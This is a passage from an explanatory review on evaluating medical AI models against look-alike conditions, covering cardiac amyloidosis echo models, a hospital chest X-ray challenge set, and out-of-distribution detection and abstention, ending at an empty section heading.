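When a model makes some errors, as most do, the number of patients needed depends on the lowest specificity the clinic would accept. Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many patients would give an 80% chance of showing that a model is above that minimum. For a model with an expected specificity of 95%, the test needs 37 patients if the minimum is 80%, 68 if it is 85% and 203 if it is 90%.

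Overall specificity has its own margin of error. The variance of the estimate is the sum of w_k² × Sp_k × (1 − Sp_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of test patients who have mimic k. With 30 patients in each of the five groups, the estimate for the nerve and muscle clinic would have a 95% margin of about ±11 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty would come from neuropathy, because it has 60% of the weight. Testing 120 patients with neuropathy and keeping 30 in each other group would reduce the margin to about ±6 points.

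Small groups also exaggerate the worst result. Suppose a model has a true specificity of 90% on each of ten mimics, and researchers test 30 patients with each. There is a 53% chance that the model's measured specificity will be 80% or lower on at least one mimic. Researchers should test the model on new patients with that mimic before concluding that it fails on the condition.

### A hospital's challenge dataset

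Sanayei and colleagues tried their procedure at Trillium Health Partners, a community hospital system in Ontario that was considering an AI tool for chest X-rays. The tool flags images with any abnormality so that radiologists can read them first. Its developer reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%.

The researchers collected 410 X-rays. The 250 most recent represented ordinary use, and the other 160 were "edge cases", found mostly by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "metastasis" or "situs inversus". A radiologist confirmed the labels.

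| Images | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Recent X-rays | 250 | 75% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% |
| A single finding and no others | 20 | 50% |

Specificity on the recent X-rays was 83%. The tool and three comparison models all missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can indicate a surgical emergency.

The edge-case groups were small. With 20 images, a sensitivity of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. The drop from 96% to 75% on the recent X-rays is much more certain, and finding it required no special selection of cases. The edge cases mainly helped show which kinds of abnormality the tool might miss.

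All of the edge cases were abnormal except for 20 normal images of poor quality, so they measured sensitivity. Sanayei and colleagues say they did not look for difficult negative cases because a triage tool's main job is to avoid missing disease. The study shows that a hospital can assemble a test of this kind, but it provides little evidence about false positives on mimics, since measuring those would require difficult negative cases.

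The hospital takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, so the test set was about 1% of a year's images. The researchers estimated that radiologists could have gathered more than 80% of it in six months of routine work, and 96% in a year. The rest would have required up to three years of records. The rarest condition would determine how long it takes to build a test set of look-alikes. A clinic that sees ten patients a year with one of them would need three years to reach 30, and confirming each diagnosis might require more than rereading the image.

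### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A hospital's list of mimics can't include a problem nobody has thought of. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that needs no list of diagnoses. It searches for a group of cases on which the models that perform better elsewhere perform worse.

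The researchers used four collections of chest X-rays to train 1,800 models to tell abnormal images from normal ones. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Models that were more accurate on the original collections were usually more accurate on the new one too, with a correlation of 0.86. OODSelect searched for a subset of the new collection in which this correlation was as low as possible. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the new collection, the correlation was −0.60.

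The subset was chosen with one group of models and checked with another, so the result was not simply a product of the first group's chance errors. The result held, though with a different strength, when the two groups used different types of network. Selecting the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, which suggests that the subset was more than a collection of difficult or mislabelled images.

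According to MIT, some of the best models at one hospital are the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 supports the weaker claim that better models at the first hospital tended to do worse on those patients, with many exceptions.

It is also unclear who those patients were. Salaudeen and colleagues report that "Pleural Other", a category of lung-lining abnormalities, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection. But 39% of the subset was labeled "No Finding", and the two labels should not overlap, so these percentages can't all refer to the same total. The subset also differed from the full collection in sex, race and the presence of medical devices.

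The researchers also used a general-purpose image model to choose the images least similar to the training data, but this did not find the failing groups. That is a reason not to rely on computed similarity alone, although a search for mimics would look for images close to the confirmed cases rather than far from the training data.

Few hospitals could train 1,800 models, but a hospital could compare a handful of candidate models on each diagnosis and check whether their ranking reverses. The ranking of MedSigLIP and CheXficient reversed when researchers kept the same tuberculosis cases but changed the controls.

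### Does a test on mimics exaggerate failure?

Presenting a specificity of 40% on one mimic as a model's overall specificity makes the model look worse than it would be in use, because no clinic sees only mimics. FDA likewise warns that "stress testing", its term for adding challenging cases, introduces bias into a study.

Weighting corrects for a test set that has too many patients with a mimic. Suppose the mimic accounts for 5% of a clinic's patients without the target disease, and specificity is 95% for the rest. The weighted overall specificity is then 92%. But patients with the mimic would still receive 39% of the false positives, so the low specificity for the mimic matters to the doctors who follow up those results.

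Weighting can't correct for choosing the hardest patients within a diagnosis. If researchers select only the patients with high blood pressure whose hearts look most like amyloidosis, the measured specificity will be too low for high blood pressure in general, whatever weight they give that group. They can avoid this by including consecutive or randomly chosen patients with each mimic and reporting any hand-picked cases separately.

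## Does training on look-alike conditions solve the problem?

Training on look-alike conditions helps, but it does not solve the problem. One cardiac amyloidosis model, trained on patients with several conditions that mimic the disease, had a specificity of 93% in a large external test. Among patients whose doctors suspected amyloidosis and ordered a bone scan, its specificity was 86%, and it missed nearly a quarter of the amyloidosis cases it classified.

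Amyloidosis, which thickens the heart, is useful for studying this question because several groups have trained ultrasound models on people whose hearts are thick for other reasons. Most cases come from one of two misfolded proteins, transthyretin or the light chains that abnormal blood cells produce. Treatments that prolong life now exist for both types, so a missed diagnosis does more harm than it once did. Bukhari (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis* that doctors often find the disease only after irreversible damage, largely because it resembles more common conditions. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* that 42% of patients with the transthyretin type wait more than four years after their first heart symptoms for a diagnosis.

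### A model trained on five kinds of control

In *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip*, Slivnick, Hawkes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,349 patients with amyloidosis and 1,263 controls of similar age, sex and race. The controls included 331 people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 243 with aortic stenosis and 243 with hearts enlarged by high blood pressure. Another 188 had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat.

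The remaining 258 had multiple myeloma or a milder disorder of the same blood cells. These disorders can lead to light-chain amyloidosis, so doctors need to know whether the heart is affected. Some of these controls may have had normal hearts.

The model's output is "likely", "unlikely" or "uncertain". Ultromics sells it as EchoGo Amyloidosis, and several of the study's authors work for the company. The external test covered 597 patients with amyloidosis and 2,122 controls from 18 sites. The accuracy figures below exclude the uncertain results.

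| Patients tested | Uncertain | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,719 | 13% | 0.93 | 85% | 93% |
| 570 matched on age, sex and wall thickness | 14% | 0.92 | 84% | 91% |
| 347 referred for a bone scan | 17% | 0.86 | 77% | 86% |

Few of the controls in the first row were close mimics. Only 138 had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or a heart thickened by high blood pressure, while 707 had HFpEF and 1,010 were other patients whose doctors had ordered a heart ultrasound. The last 267 had a negative bone scan after a doctor suspected amyloidosis.

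The bone-scan group is the most like the patients a heart specialist has to assess, because a doctor had already considered amyloidosis in every patient and each one then had a test for it. Most of the other controls never had that test. The model wrongly flagged about 14% of the controls in this group and 6% of the rest, based on calculations from the published percentages.

The controls may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Sensitivity also fell, so the cases that doctors referred for a scan may have been less obvious. There were only 80 such cases, and the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 66% to 89%. Wall thickness does not seem to be the main reason for the drop, because the AUROC stayed at 0.92 when Slivnick and colleagues matched cases and controls on it.

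Leaving out uncertain results also makes the model look more useful than it is. The published percentages imply that it correctly classified about 75% of all patients with amyloidosis and 80% of all controls. In the bone-scan group, the shares were about 64% and 72%. An uncertain result doesn't help the doctor decide, but it isn't an error, since the doctor can order another test.

Ultromics' *EchoGo Amyloidosis* page gives a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 89.7% "under intended-use conditions". That specificity is between those for the whole external test and the bone-scan group.

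### Thick walls still raise the score

In Slivnick and colleagues' results, the number of false positives varied with the thickness of the heart's back wall. A model that had learned to ignore wall thickness would make about as many false positives in thick hearts as in thin ones.

| Back wall of left ventricle | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 mm | 53% | 97% |
| 10–12 mm | 78% | 95% |
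| 12–14 mm | 82% | 92% |
| 14–16 mm | 89% | 85% |
| Over 16 mm | 93% | 84% |

The thicker the heart wall, the more often the model gave a positive result, whether or not the patient had amyloidosis. The model may still be using thickness as evidence. But thick amyloid hearts probably contain more amyloid, which would make them easier to detect by other signs, and some of the thick-walled controls may have had undiagnosed amyloidosis.

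Slivnick and colleagues conclude that the model was accurate regardless of wall thickness. That is hard to reconcile with its 53% sensitivity in the group with the thinnest walls shown here, although this group had only about 29 cases and the interval runs from 32% to 77%. Patients whose walls have not yet thickened may benefit most from an early diagnosis, but the researchers say they did not specifically test the model in early disease.

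### Better results against easier controls

Duffy and colleagues trained the model EchoNet-LVH in 2022, using patients with thick hearts from causes other than amyloidosis as controls. Its AUROC for amyloidosis was 0.83 at Stanford, where they developed it, and 0.79 in its first external test, at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The Cedars-Sinai test used the same kind of controls.

The model did much better in a later test. *International Validation of Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Amyloid Detection Algorithm* (Duffy, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2025) covers 574 patients with amyloidosis and 979 controls from five health systems in the United States and Japan. Its abstract reports an AUROC of 0.896, a sensitivity of 64.4% and a specificity of 98.8%.

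The results table in the same paper gives 0.893, 64.8% and 98.2%. The abstract's numbers match those in the preprint, *International Validation of Echocardiographic AI Amyloid Detection Algorithm*, so the abstract may be out of date. A specificity of 98.2% means 50% more false positives than a specificity of 98.8%.

The controls in 2025 were randomly selected patients aged 65 or older who had had a heart ultrasound for any reason, not patients chosen as mimics. Some had never been tested for amyloidosis, and many probably had heart walls of normal thickness.

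Cedars-Sinai took part in both tests, so its results can be roughly compared. The AUROC there was 0.79 in 2022, when the comparison patients also had thick hearts, and 0.935 in 2025, when they were randomly selected older patients. The researchers had not retrained the model in between.

The choice of controls is the most likely reason for the difference, but the cases may also have changed. The 2025 score also combined the model's reading of the video with a measurement of wall thickness, which helps most when the controls have normal walls. The higher AUROC is therefore not evidence that EchoNet-LVH got better at recognising mimics.

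The model's sensitivity was low partly because Duffy and colleagues chose a high threshold in advance. Amyloidosis is rare, and they wanted few false positives. At that threshold, the model missed more than a third of the cases.

### Two models on the same patients

Hourmozdi and colleagues compared EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo on 176 patients with transthyretin amyloidosis and 3,192 controls with heart failure, all from one health system in the Chicago area. They also tested the Mayo score, which uses age, sex, a history of high blood pressure and a few ultrasound measurements, including heart wall thickness. They repeated the analysis on the 504 patients whose heart walls were at least moderately thickened.

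| Method | Patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | All | 0.79 | 65% | 86% |
| Mayo score | Thick walls | 0.60 | 82% | 40% |
| EchoNet-LVH | All | 0.88 | 57% | 98% |
| EchoNet-LVH | Thick walls | 0.91 | 66% | 96% |
| EchoGo | All | 0.92 | 85% | 91% |
| EchoGo | Thick walls | 0.93 | 92% | 85% |

This is good evidence that models trained on mimics can learn more than wall thickness. Once nearly everyone had thick walls, the Mayo score did little better than chance, while both AI models ranked patients about as well as before. EchoGo's specificity fell by six points and its sensitivity rose by seven, as would happen if thick walls raised everyone's score by a similar amount. A higher threshold for patients with thick walls could reverse both changes.

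The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from training on mimics, because the AI models also used whole videos, while the Mayo score used only a few numbers. A fairer comparison would train two copies of the same network, one with mimics and one without, and test both on the same thick hearts. Duffy and colleagues' 2022 experiment with normal controls comes closest to this.

The two models' different sensitivities mostly reflect their thresholds, since Hourmozdi and colleagues found similar results when they used the same threshold for both. They excluded 1,432 of the 4,800 patients, usually because at least one model could not produce a usable result. Developers of both models were among the study's authors.

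### Results for each mimic

*Diagnosis of Cardiac Amyloidosis on Echocardiography Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives separate results for four mimics. Ioannou, Khouri and colleagues tested a model called Us2.ca at Duke University in the United States and at a heart centre in Osaka, Japan. The 515 patients with amyloidosis and 890 controls came from the same two centres, and every control had a thick heart from another cause.

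Like EchoGo, Us2.ca can decline to give an answer. It did so for about 13% of patients at each centre.

| Mimic | AUROC, clear answers only | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.93 | 0.91 |

No mimic stands out as especially difficult. But these figures are AUROCs, and to estimate false positives, a clinic would also need the specificity for each mimic at the threshold the model uses. Across all controls, specificity was 88% at Duke and 85% in Osaka when the model gave a clear answer. It fell to 84% and 82% when Ioannou and colleagues used a single threshold to classify everyone.

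These results are close to the average for the field. *Machine learning-based methods in diagnosing cardiac amyloidosis*, a meta-analysis, gives a pooled sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 86% for ultrasound models. If the controls in the pooled studies differed as much as those in the studies above, these averages don't show how accurate a model would be in any particular clinic.

Most of Us2.ca's training controls were not known mimics. Only 604 of the 2,130 had thick hearts and had tested negative for amyloidosis, all at a specialist centre in London. The other 1,526 came from a hospital in Taipei and included healthy people and patients with high blood pressure or a weak heart. Sonographers had judged from the images alone that none of the 1,526 appeared to have amyloidosis.

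The Taipei group excluded people with significant valve disease or end-stage kidney disease, but Us2.ca did about as well on aortic stenosis and kidney disease as on high blood pressure. Learning from some causes of a thick heart may therefore help a model with others. However, the London group had no such exclusions, so it could have supplied examples of both diseases. Training a model on all but one look-alike condition, then testing it on the one left out, would show whether what it learns carries over.

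Every patient with amyloidosis in the training data came from London, while 72% of the controls came from Taipei, so the model could have gained accuracy by telling the two hospitals apart. Its accuracy was 96% on new patients from those hospitals and about 88% at Duke and in Osaka. Harder controls probably explain some of that fall. A model that relied mainly on the hospital would have done much worse at Duke, where cases and controls came from the same place.

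Some of the authors work for Us2.ai, the company that developed the model, and one is a co-founder.

### When ordinary patients are missing from training

A training set can contain too many mimics and too few ordinary patients. Vrudhula and colleagues trained an ECG model using only patients with thick hearts as the comparison group, and it did badly among general patients.

The cases in that test came from diagnosis codes, so Vrudhula and colleagues also tested the model on cases that an amyloidosis clinic had confirmed. The model's AUROC was 0.690, compared with 0.844 for a model trained against patients of every kind. Mislabeled test cases can't explain a difference that large.

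The ultrasound models seem to have avoided this failure. EchoNet-LVH was trained only against patients with thick hearts, yet it did well against randomly selected older patients. EchoGo had an AUROC of 0.93 and a specificity of 96% in a broad group of more than 7,000 patients, 89 of whom had amyloidosis. However, its developers had used the same group to set its threshold.

One possible reason is that an ultrasound shows a normal heart wall directly, whereas an ECG gives only indirect signs of it. EchoNet-LVH also measures the wall separately, and some of EchoGo's controls with blood disorders may have had normal hearts. Developers without these advantages can also train on ordinary patients, alongside patients with look-alike conditions.

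### When a patient has both diseases

Training on a look-alike condition can teach a model to treat signs of that condition as evidence against the target disease, which is a problem when patients have both. Vrudhula and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of patients with severe aortic stenosis who have a new valve inserted through a catheter also have transthyretin amyloidosis.

Suppose that signs of a narrowed aortic valve appear in 20% of a model's training controls but only 5% of its amyloidosis cases. The likelihood ratio for those signs is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If a patient's other findings suggest a 50% chance of amyloidosis, the valve signs would reduce it to 20%. But the share of controls with these signs depends on how many people with narrowed valves the researchers recruited. In a clinic, the same signs might not be evidence against amyloidosis.

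In 2022, Duffy and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no model for each disease, partly so that a patient could test positive for both amyloidosis and aortic stenosis. But the problem in the example remains, because the amyloidosis model's controls still included patients with aortic stenosis.

### Mimics that are really the target disease

Some people recorded as having a look-alike condition actually have undiagnosed amyloidosis. The model can learn to call some amyloid hearts negative if these people are among the training controls, and its specificity will look too low if they are among the test controls.

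Slivnick and colleagues did not test all of their controls for amyloidosis, but they reviewed medical records and removed anyone later diagnosed with it. In one analysis, they assumed that 6.3% of people with HFpEF have transthyretin amyloidosis. At that rate, about 45 of the 707 HFpEF controls in their external test would have had it. If EchoGo detected these patients at the same rate as the known cases, they would account for roughly a quarter of its apparent false positives.

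Hidden cases might also help explain why EchoGo's specificity was lower in Black patients (85%) than in White patients (95%). Vrudhula and colleagues note that a hereditary form of the disease disproportionately affects Black Americans and often goes undiagnosed. But thicker walls were also more common among controls whom EchoGo misclassified or could not classify, so the model may make more mistakes in some groups.

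Undiagnosed cases cannot easily explain the results in the bone-scan group, because its controls had tested negative. If some of the apparent false positives among the other controls were correct, the gap between them and the bone-scan group is wider than it appears.

### Rare mimics, new mimics and new hospitals

Fabry disease and sarcoidosis can also thicken the heart, but neither Slivnick and colleagues nor Duffy and colleagues name either disease among their control groups. A hospital may have only a handful of such patients. Adding them to the training set might not improve the model much, and would leave too few to test it. EchoGo's external test included only 59 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, even though it is a much more familiar mimic.

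Training a skin-disease model on a look-alike condition did not always make it perform well on that condition. The mpox model did badly on Ehlers–Danlos syndrome and the leishmaniasis app did badly on sporotrichosis, although each had been trained on examples of the condition in question.

However, carefully choosing which cases to add can help. Google's skin model improved more with extra cases of unfamiliar conditions than with randomly chosen cases. That experiment covered many skin conditions rather than one target disease and its mimics, so the gain for an amyloidosis model could be quite different.

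Developers canntrain a model on a look-alike condition they do not know about. Training on look-alikes also does not prepare a model for a new hospital. The tuberculosis classifier trained with sick controls was nearly perfect on its own image collection but poor on two others. EchoNet-LVH's performance dropped much less, but its AUROC for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy still fell from 0.98 at Stanford to 0.89 at Cedars-Sinai, even though the controls at both hospitals had other causes of a thick heart.

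### Screening ordinary patients

Running a model on everyone who has a heart ultrasound avoids the need to choose controls. Us2.ai describes such a study in *Uncovering hidden cardiac amyloidosis with AI echo*. Of the patients whom the AI flagged and doctors then evaluated for the first time, 47% had amyloidosis (95% interval 35% to 60%). The software combined Us2.ca, a deep-learning model, with standard heart measurements, so the result does not show how well Us2.ca performs alone.

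Consultant360 reports on another prospective study, SCAN-MP, which researchers presented in March 2026. They concluded that an ultrasound model had a high negative predictive value, meaning that most of its negative results were correct. A high value is easier to achieve when the disease is uncommon. If 5% of patients had amyloidosis, a program that called everyone negative would have a negative predictive value of 95%.

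A prospective trial of EchoNet-LVH was due to finish in November 2026. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *AI Echocardiographic Screening of Cardiac Amyloidosis*, the researchers planned to run the unchanged model on about 100,000 ultrasound studies from each site and expected it to flag about 500 patients.

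## Can a model tell that a case lies outside what it knows?

A model can usually tell only when the case is very different from its training data. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested a method for spotting unfamiliar images, treating normal chest X-rays and ones with pneumonia as familiar. The method separated everyday photographs from these X-rays perfectly. When the unfamiliar images were chest X-rays with other findings, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66.

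Researchers call such a method an OOD detector. The diagnostic model's score estimates which disease a patient has, and the detector adds a second score that estimates how familiar the case is. If the second score falls below a threshold, the program abstains, which means it withholds the diagnosis and passes the case to a person.

A detector's AUROC measures how well it ranks familiar cases above unfamiliar ones. Researchers often also set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, then report how many unfamiliar cases also pass.

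### How detectors measure familiarity

The simplest detector uses the diagnostic model's highest probability:

C(x) = max_c p_c(x)

For case x, the model gives each diagnosis c a probability p_c(x), and C(x) is the highest of these probabilities. A low C(x) or a high entropy, H(x) = −Σ p_c(x) log p_c(x), means that no diagnosis stands out. Neither measure requires extra training, but if a patient has a disease that isn't on the model's list, the model can still give a high probability to one that is.

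Other detectors measure distance. Before a neural network gives an answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features, written f(x). The Mahalanobis distance between a new case and diagnosis c is:

M_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

In this formula, μ_c is the average of the features in training cases with diagnosis c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the distance to the closest diagnosis. A difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A case that differs from the average by 5 units in only one feature has a distance of 0.5 if that feature is the more variable one, and 5 if it is the other.

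A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far f(x) is from the most similar training cases. The hospital therefore needs the training data or its features, which privacy rules often prevent it from holding. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the developer and the hospital jointly train a small network to separate each new image from the training images. They exchange only the network's parameters. An unusual image should take fewer rounds to separate. Training takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. On microscope images of tumour cells, the AUROC was 0.98 for images from quite different medical uses but 0.69 for those from other tumour types, scanners or laboratories.

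Reconstruction detectors use a generative model trained on familiar images. The model degrades a new image x, for example by adding noise, and then rebuilds it as x̂. A simple score is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². This method assumes that the model will rebuild unfamiliar images badly, but Abdi and colleagues point out that it can also rebuild abnormal medical images faithfully. Other detectors estimate how probable the whole image is, but generative models often assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

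Abdi and colleagues test images without reconstructing them. Noise is added to each image in five steps, and their model estimates the noise at each step. The detector then scores these estimates and how quickly they change. This takes 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a reconstruction method.

Developers can also train the diagnostic model on artificial outliers, images or features that stand in for unknown diseases. They minimise this quantity:

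L = L_known − (average entropy on the outliers)

The training loss has two terms. L_known is the usual penalty for errors on known diagnoses, and the other term rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly when it receives an outlier, an image that stands in for an unknown disease. How well this works depends on how closely the outliers resemble real unknown diseases. Earlier methods cut them from the background of training images, but normal tissue far from a lesion looks little like another disease. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the edges of lesions instead. In three tests, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with using the background.

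### Why mimics are the hardest cases

A detector can flag an unseen disease only if the disease changes whatever the detector measures, and a mimic may change it very little. In the invented example with findings A and B, 72% of patients with the mimic had A but not B, as did 36% of patients with the target disease. That combination is not unusual, so a distance computed from the two findings would be small. The model also gave these patients a 90% probability of the target disease, so a detector based on the model's highest probability would miss them too.

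A network trained to tell hearts with amyloidosis from healthy ones can discard details that distinguish amyloidosis from high blood pressure, because they do not help with its task. A detector of unfamiliar cases that uses the network's features cannot recover those details.

### Rejecting photographs

*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) describes a program that sorts MRI scans into three types of brain tumour or no tumour. It first rejects colour images, then any image with a Mahalanobis distance above 80, a highest probability below 0.80 or an entropy above 1.0.

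They tested it on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, which included photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. It told valid from invalid images with 99% accuracy, but the colour check alone, which only compares an image's red, green and blue values, reached 97%. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether it can recognise an unfamiliar brain disease.

The entropy rule probably made no difference. With four possible answers and a highest probability of at least 0.80, entropy cannot exceed 0.72 if the program uses natural logarithms, so the probability rule would already have rejected any image with an entropy above 1.0.

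The error rates for the separate checks also don't fit the combined result. If a "positive" is a rejected image, the colour check wrongly rejected 6% of the MRI scans, and adding checks could not reduce that to the reported 2%. If a "positive" is an accepted image, the later checks rejected 2% of the valid scans, which contradicts the reported result that the full program accepted all of them.

Gupta and Monga acknowledge that they left out harder cases. A brain abscess on an MRI scan would pass the colour check, and their test does not show whether the other rules would catch it.

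### Holding out whole diseases

A harder test leaves some diseases out of training and checks whether the detector flags them. Google researchers did this with rare skin conditions in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021). The model learned 26 common conditions, including acne, eczema, ringworm and melanoma. Some of the conditions held out for validation are true mimics of one of the 26. For example, granuloma annulare forms rings that doctors can mistake for ringworm, and compulsive hair-pulling can look like alopecia areata. Others, such as clubbed fingers and splitting nails, look like none of the 26, so a single score across all the held-out conditions would not show how well a detector handles the mimics.

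Later studies have the same difficulty. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on mimics. Its detector builds a reference for each known cancer from one example slide and a written description, then measures how closely a new slide matches the most similar reference. The table compares the results with those of Lai and colleagues and Abdi and colleagues.

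| Study | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | AUROC | Are they mimics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 40 skin diseases | 158 other skin diseases | 0.73 | Some may be |
| Lai and colleagues | Moles, melanoma and two other skin conditions | Four other skin conditions | 0.86 | Some are |
| Lai and colleagues | Most types of colon tissue | Three other types | 0.91 | No |
| Abdi and colleagues | Some classes from each of six image sets | The remaining classes | 0.83 (average) | Not chosen as mimics |
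| Kahya and colleagues | Two common lung cancers | Benign conditions that resemble lung cancer | 0.97 | Yes |
| Kahya and colleagues | Two common lung cancers | Rare lung cancers | 0.87 | Related cancers |
| Kahya and colleagues | Seven rare brain tumours | 118 other brain tumours | 0.93 | Some may be |

Lai and colleagues' method was the best of the nine they compared, but at the threshold that let through 95% of familiar images, it also let through 74% of the images in the 158-disease test and 56% of those with the four held-out skin conditions. One of the four, benign keratosis, can look like melanoma, but the researchers chose the groups to make the known conditions differ greatly in frequency, not to test mimics.

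The 0.83 from Abdi and colleagues is an average of scores ranging from 0.65 to 0.92. Where an image set had only two classes, they trained on healthy images and treated the diseased ones as unfamiliar. The AUROC of 0.87 on the pneumonia set, for instance, measures how well the detector separates sick lungs from healthy ones. It does not show whether a model trained to recognise pneumonia would flag a different lung disease as unfamiliar.

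The score of 0.97 from Kahya and colleagues is the most encouraging result for mimics. The benign conditions included inflammation, scarring and fluid in the lung. A Mahalanobis detector using the same slide features scored only 0.74 on them. However, the benign slides came from one research project (GTEx) and the cancers from another (TCGA), so the 0.97 may partly reflect differences in how the two projects prepared their slides.

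Another of their tests suggests that this effect may be small. When lung cancers from a third project were the familiar cases, the AUROC for breast cancer was 0.95 to 0.96, whether the breast slides came from that same project or from two others. However, none of those slides came from GTEx, so the test is not conclusive.

The brain tumour slides all came from one collection, so a change of source can't explain the AUROC of 0.93. At the usual threshold, 28% of the unfamiliar tumours still passed as familiar. When the researchers scored small patches of tissue instead of whole slides, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and 71% passed. They suggest that patches lack the surrounding tissue needed to see subtle differences.

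Islam and colleagues got their much lower chest X-ray results with a detector that combined features and text matches using the Mahalanobis distance. None of the eight methods they compared scored above 0.66 on X-rays with other findings. Some of those findings can resemble pneumonia, but the researchers did not select them for that reason. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.96 or higher on children's X-rays, so it was much better at detecting a different kind of patient than a different disease.

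Islam and colleagues' brain MRI test gave an AUROC of almost 1, with healthy brains as the familiar cases and brains with a glioma, a type of tumour, as the unfamiliar ones. They call this near-OOD, but a glioma does not mimic a healthy brain. The two groups of scans also came from different collections, so the detector could have relied on differences in how the scans were made.

### The invisible gorilla effect

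*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the usual assumption that an unfamiliar image is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more easily if it resembles what they are watching.

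Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors of unfamiliar images on photographs that contained these objects. The lesions in these photographs were reddish on average, and the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

Across the ink and colour-chart tests, detectors that use internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the object's colour did not resemble a lesion, while those that rely mainly on the model's output lost 1.5. Digitally recolouring the charts produced a similar pattern, so the difference was not due only to which photographs contained which colours.

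The researchers also trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector found dark squares more easily.

The Mahalanobis formula may explain much of this, because it gives less weight to features that vary a lot in training, and changes in ink colour tended to affect those features. Removing the five combinations of features most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors.

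The medical tests used ink, charts and squares, not unseen diseases, so they do not show that a detector would catch a mimic. Red ink shares only its colour with a skin lesion and still has an unusual shape and texture, whereas a mimic may match the lesion in all three.

The effect would be more worrying if it extended to unseen diseases that don't look like the usual lesion. A detector developed with reddish lesions might then treat a very dark one as familiar. Missing an unusual colour can matter, since the skin model's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points with black ink. A clinic therefore can't assume that a detector will catch the diseases that look most different to a doctor.

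### How many cases, and how many errors

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a skin disease that the model never learned. At the rates in Lai and colleagues' 158-disease test, the detector would pass 71 patients to a doctor, 45 with familiar diseases and 26 with unfamiliar ones. The other 74 patients with unfamiliar diseases would receive a wrong diagnosis from the model's list. The model was also wrong on 27% of familiar images, so there would be at least 200 more errors among patients with familiar diseases.

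A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar diseases but defer more patients. In the chest X-ray test, catching 95% of the unfamiliar findings would have meant also deferring 85% to 95% of the familiar X-rays, leaving too few answers for the model to be of much use to a hospital.

Abstention can work better for ordinary errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classifies orthopaedic notes and defers 27.7% of them. It was 84.4% accurate on the notes it kept, compared with 71.5% when it classified every note. It deferred about 861 of the notes it would have misclassified and kept about 564.

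Those figures imply a test of about 5,000 notes, of which the system deferred nearly 1,400. It would have gotten about 62% of those wrong, so it was fairly good at choosing which notes to defer. But deferral left 40% of its errors in place, and the test did not cover unseen diseases. In the tuberculosis study, two models made so many confident errors on sick controls that deferring uncertain cases helped little.

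An overall error rate can also hide errors on rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions when a model's confidence is less accurate for some diagnoses than others. For example, a model that is overconfident about a rare disease may give wrong answers on it while deferring cases of common diseases that it would have answered correctly. A low overall deferral rate, such as the 13% of uncertain results from one amyloidosis model, does not show whether the model defers the right patients.

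### Who takes the deferred cases?

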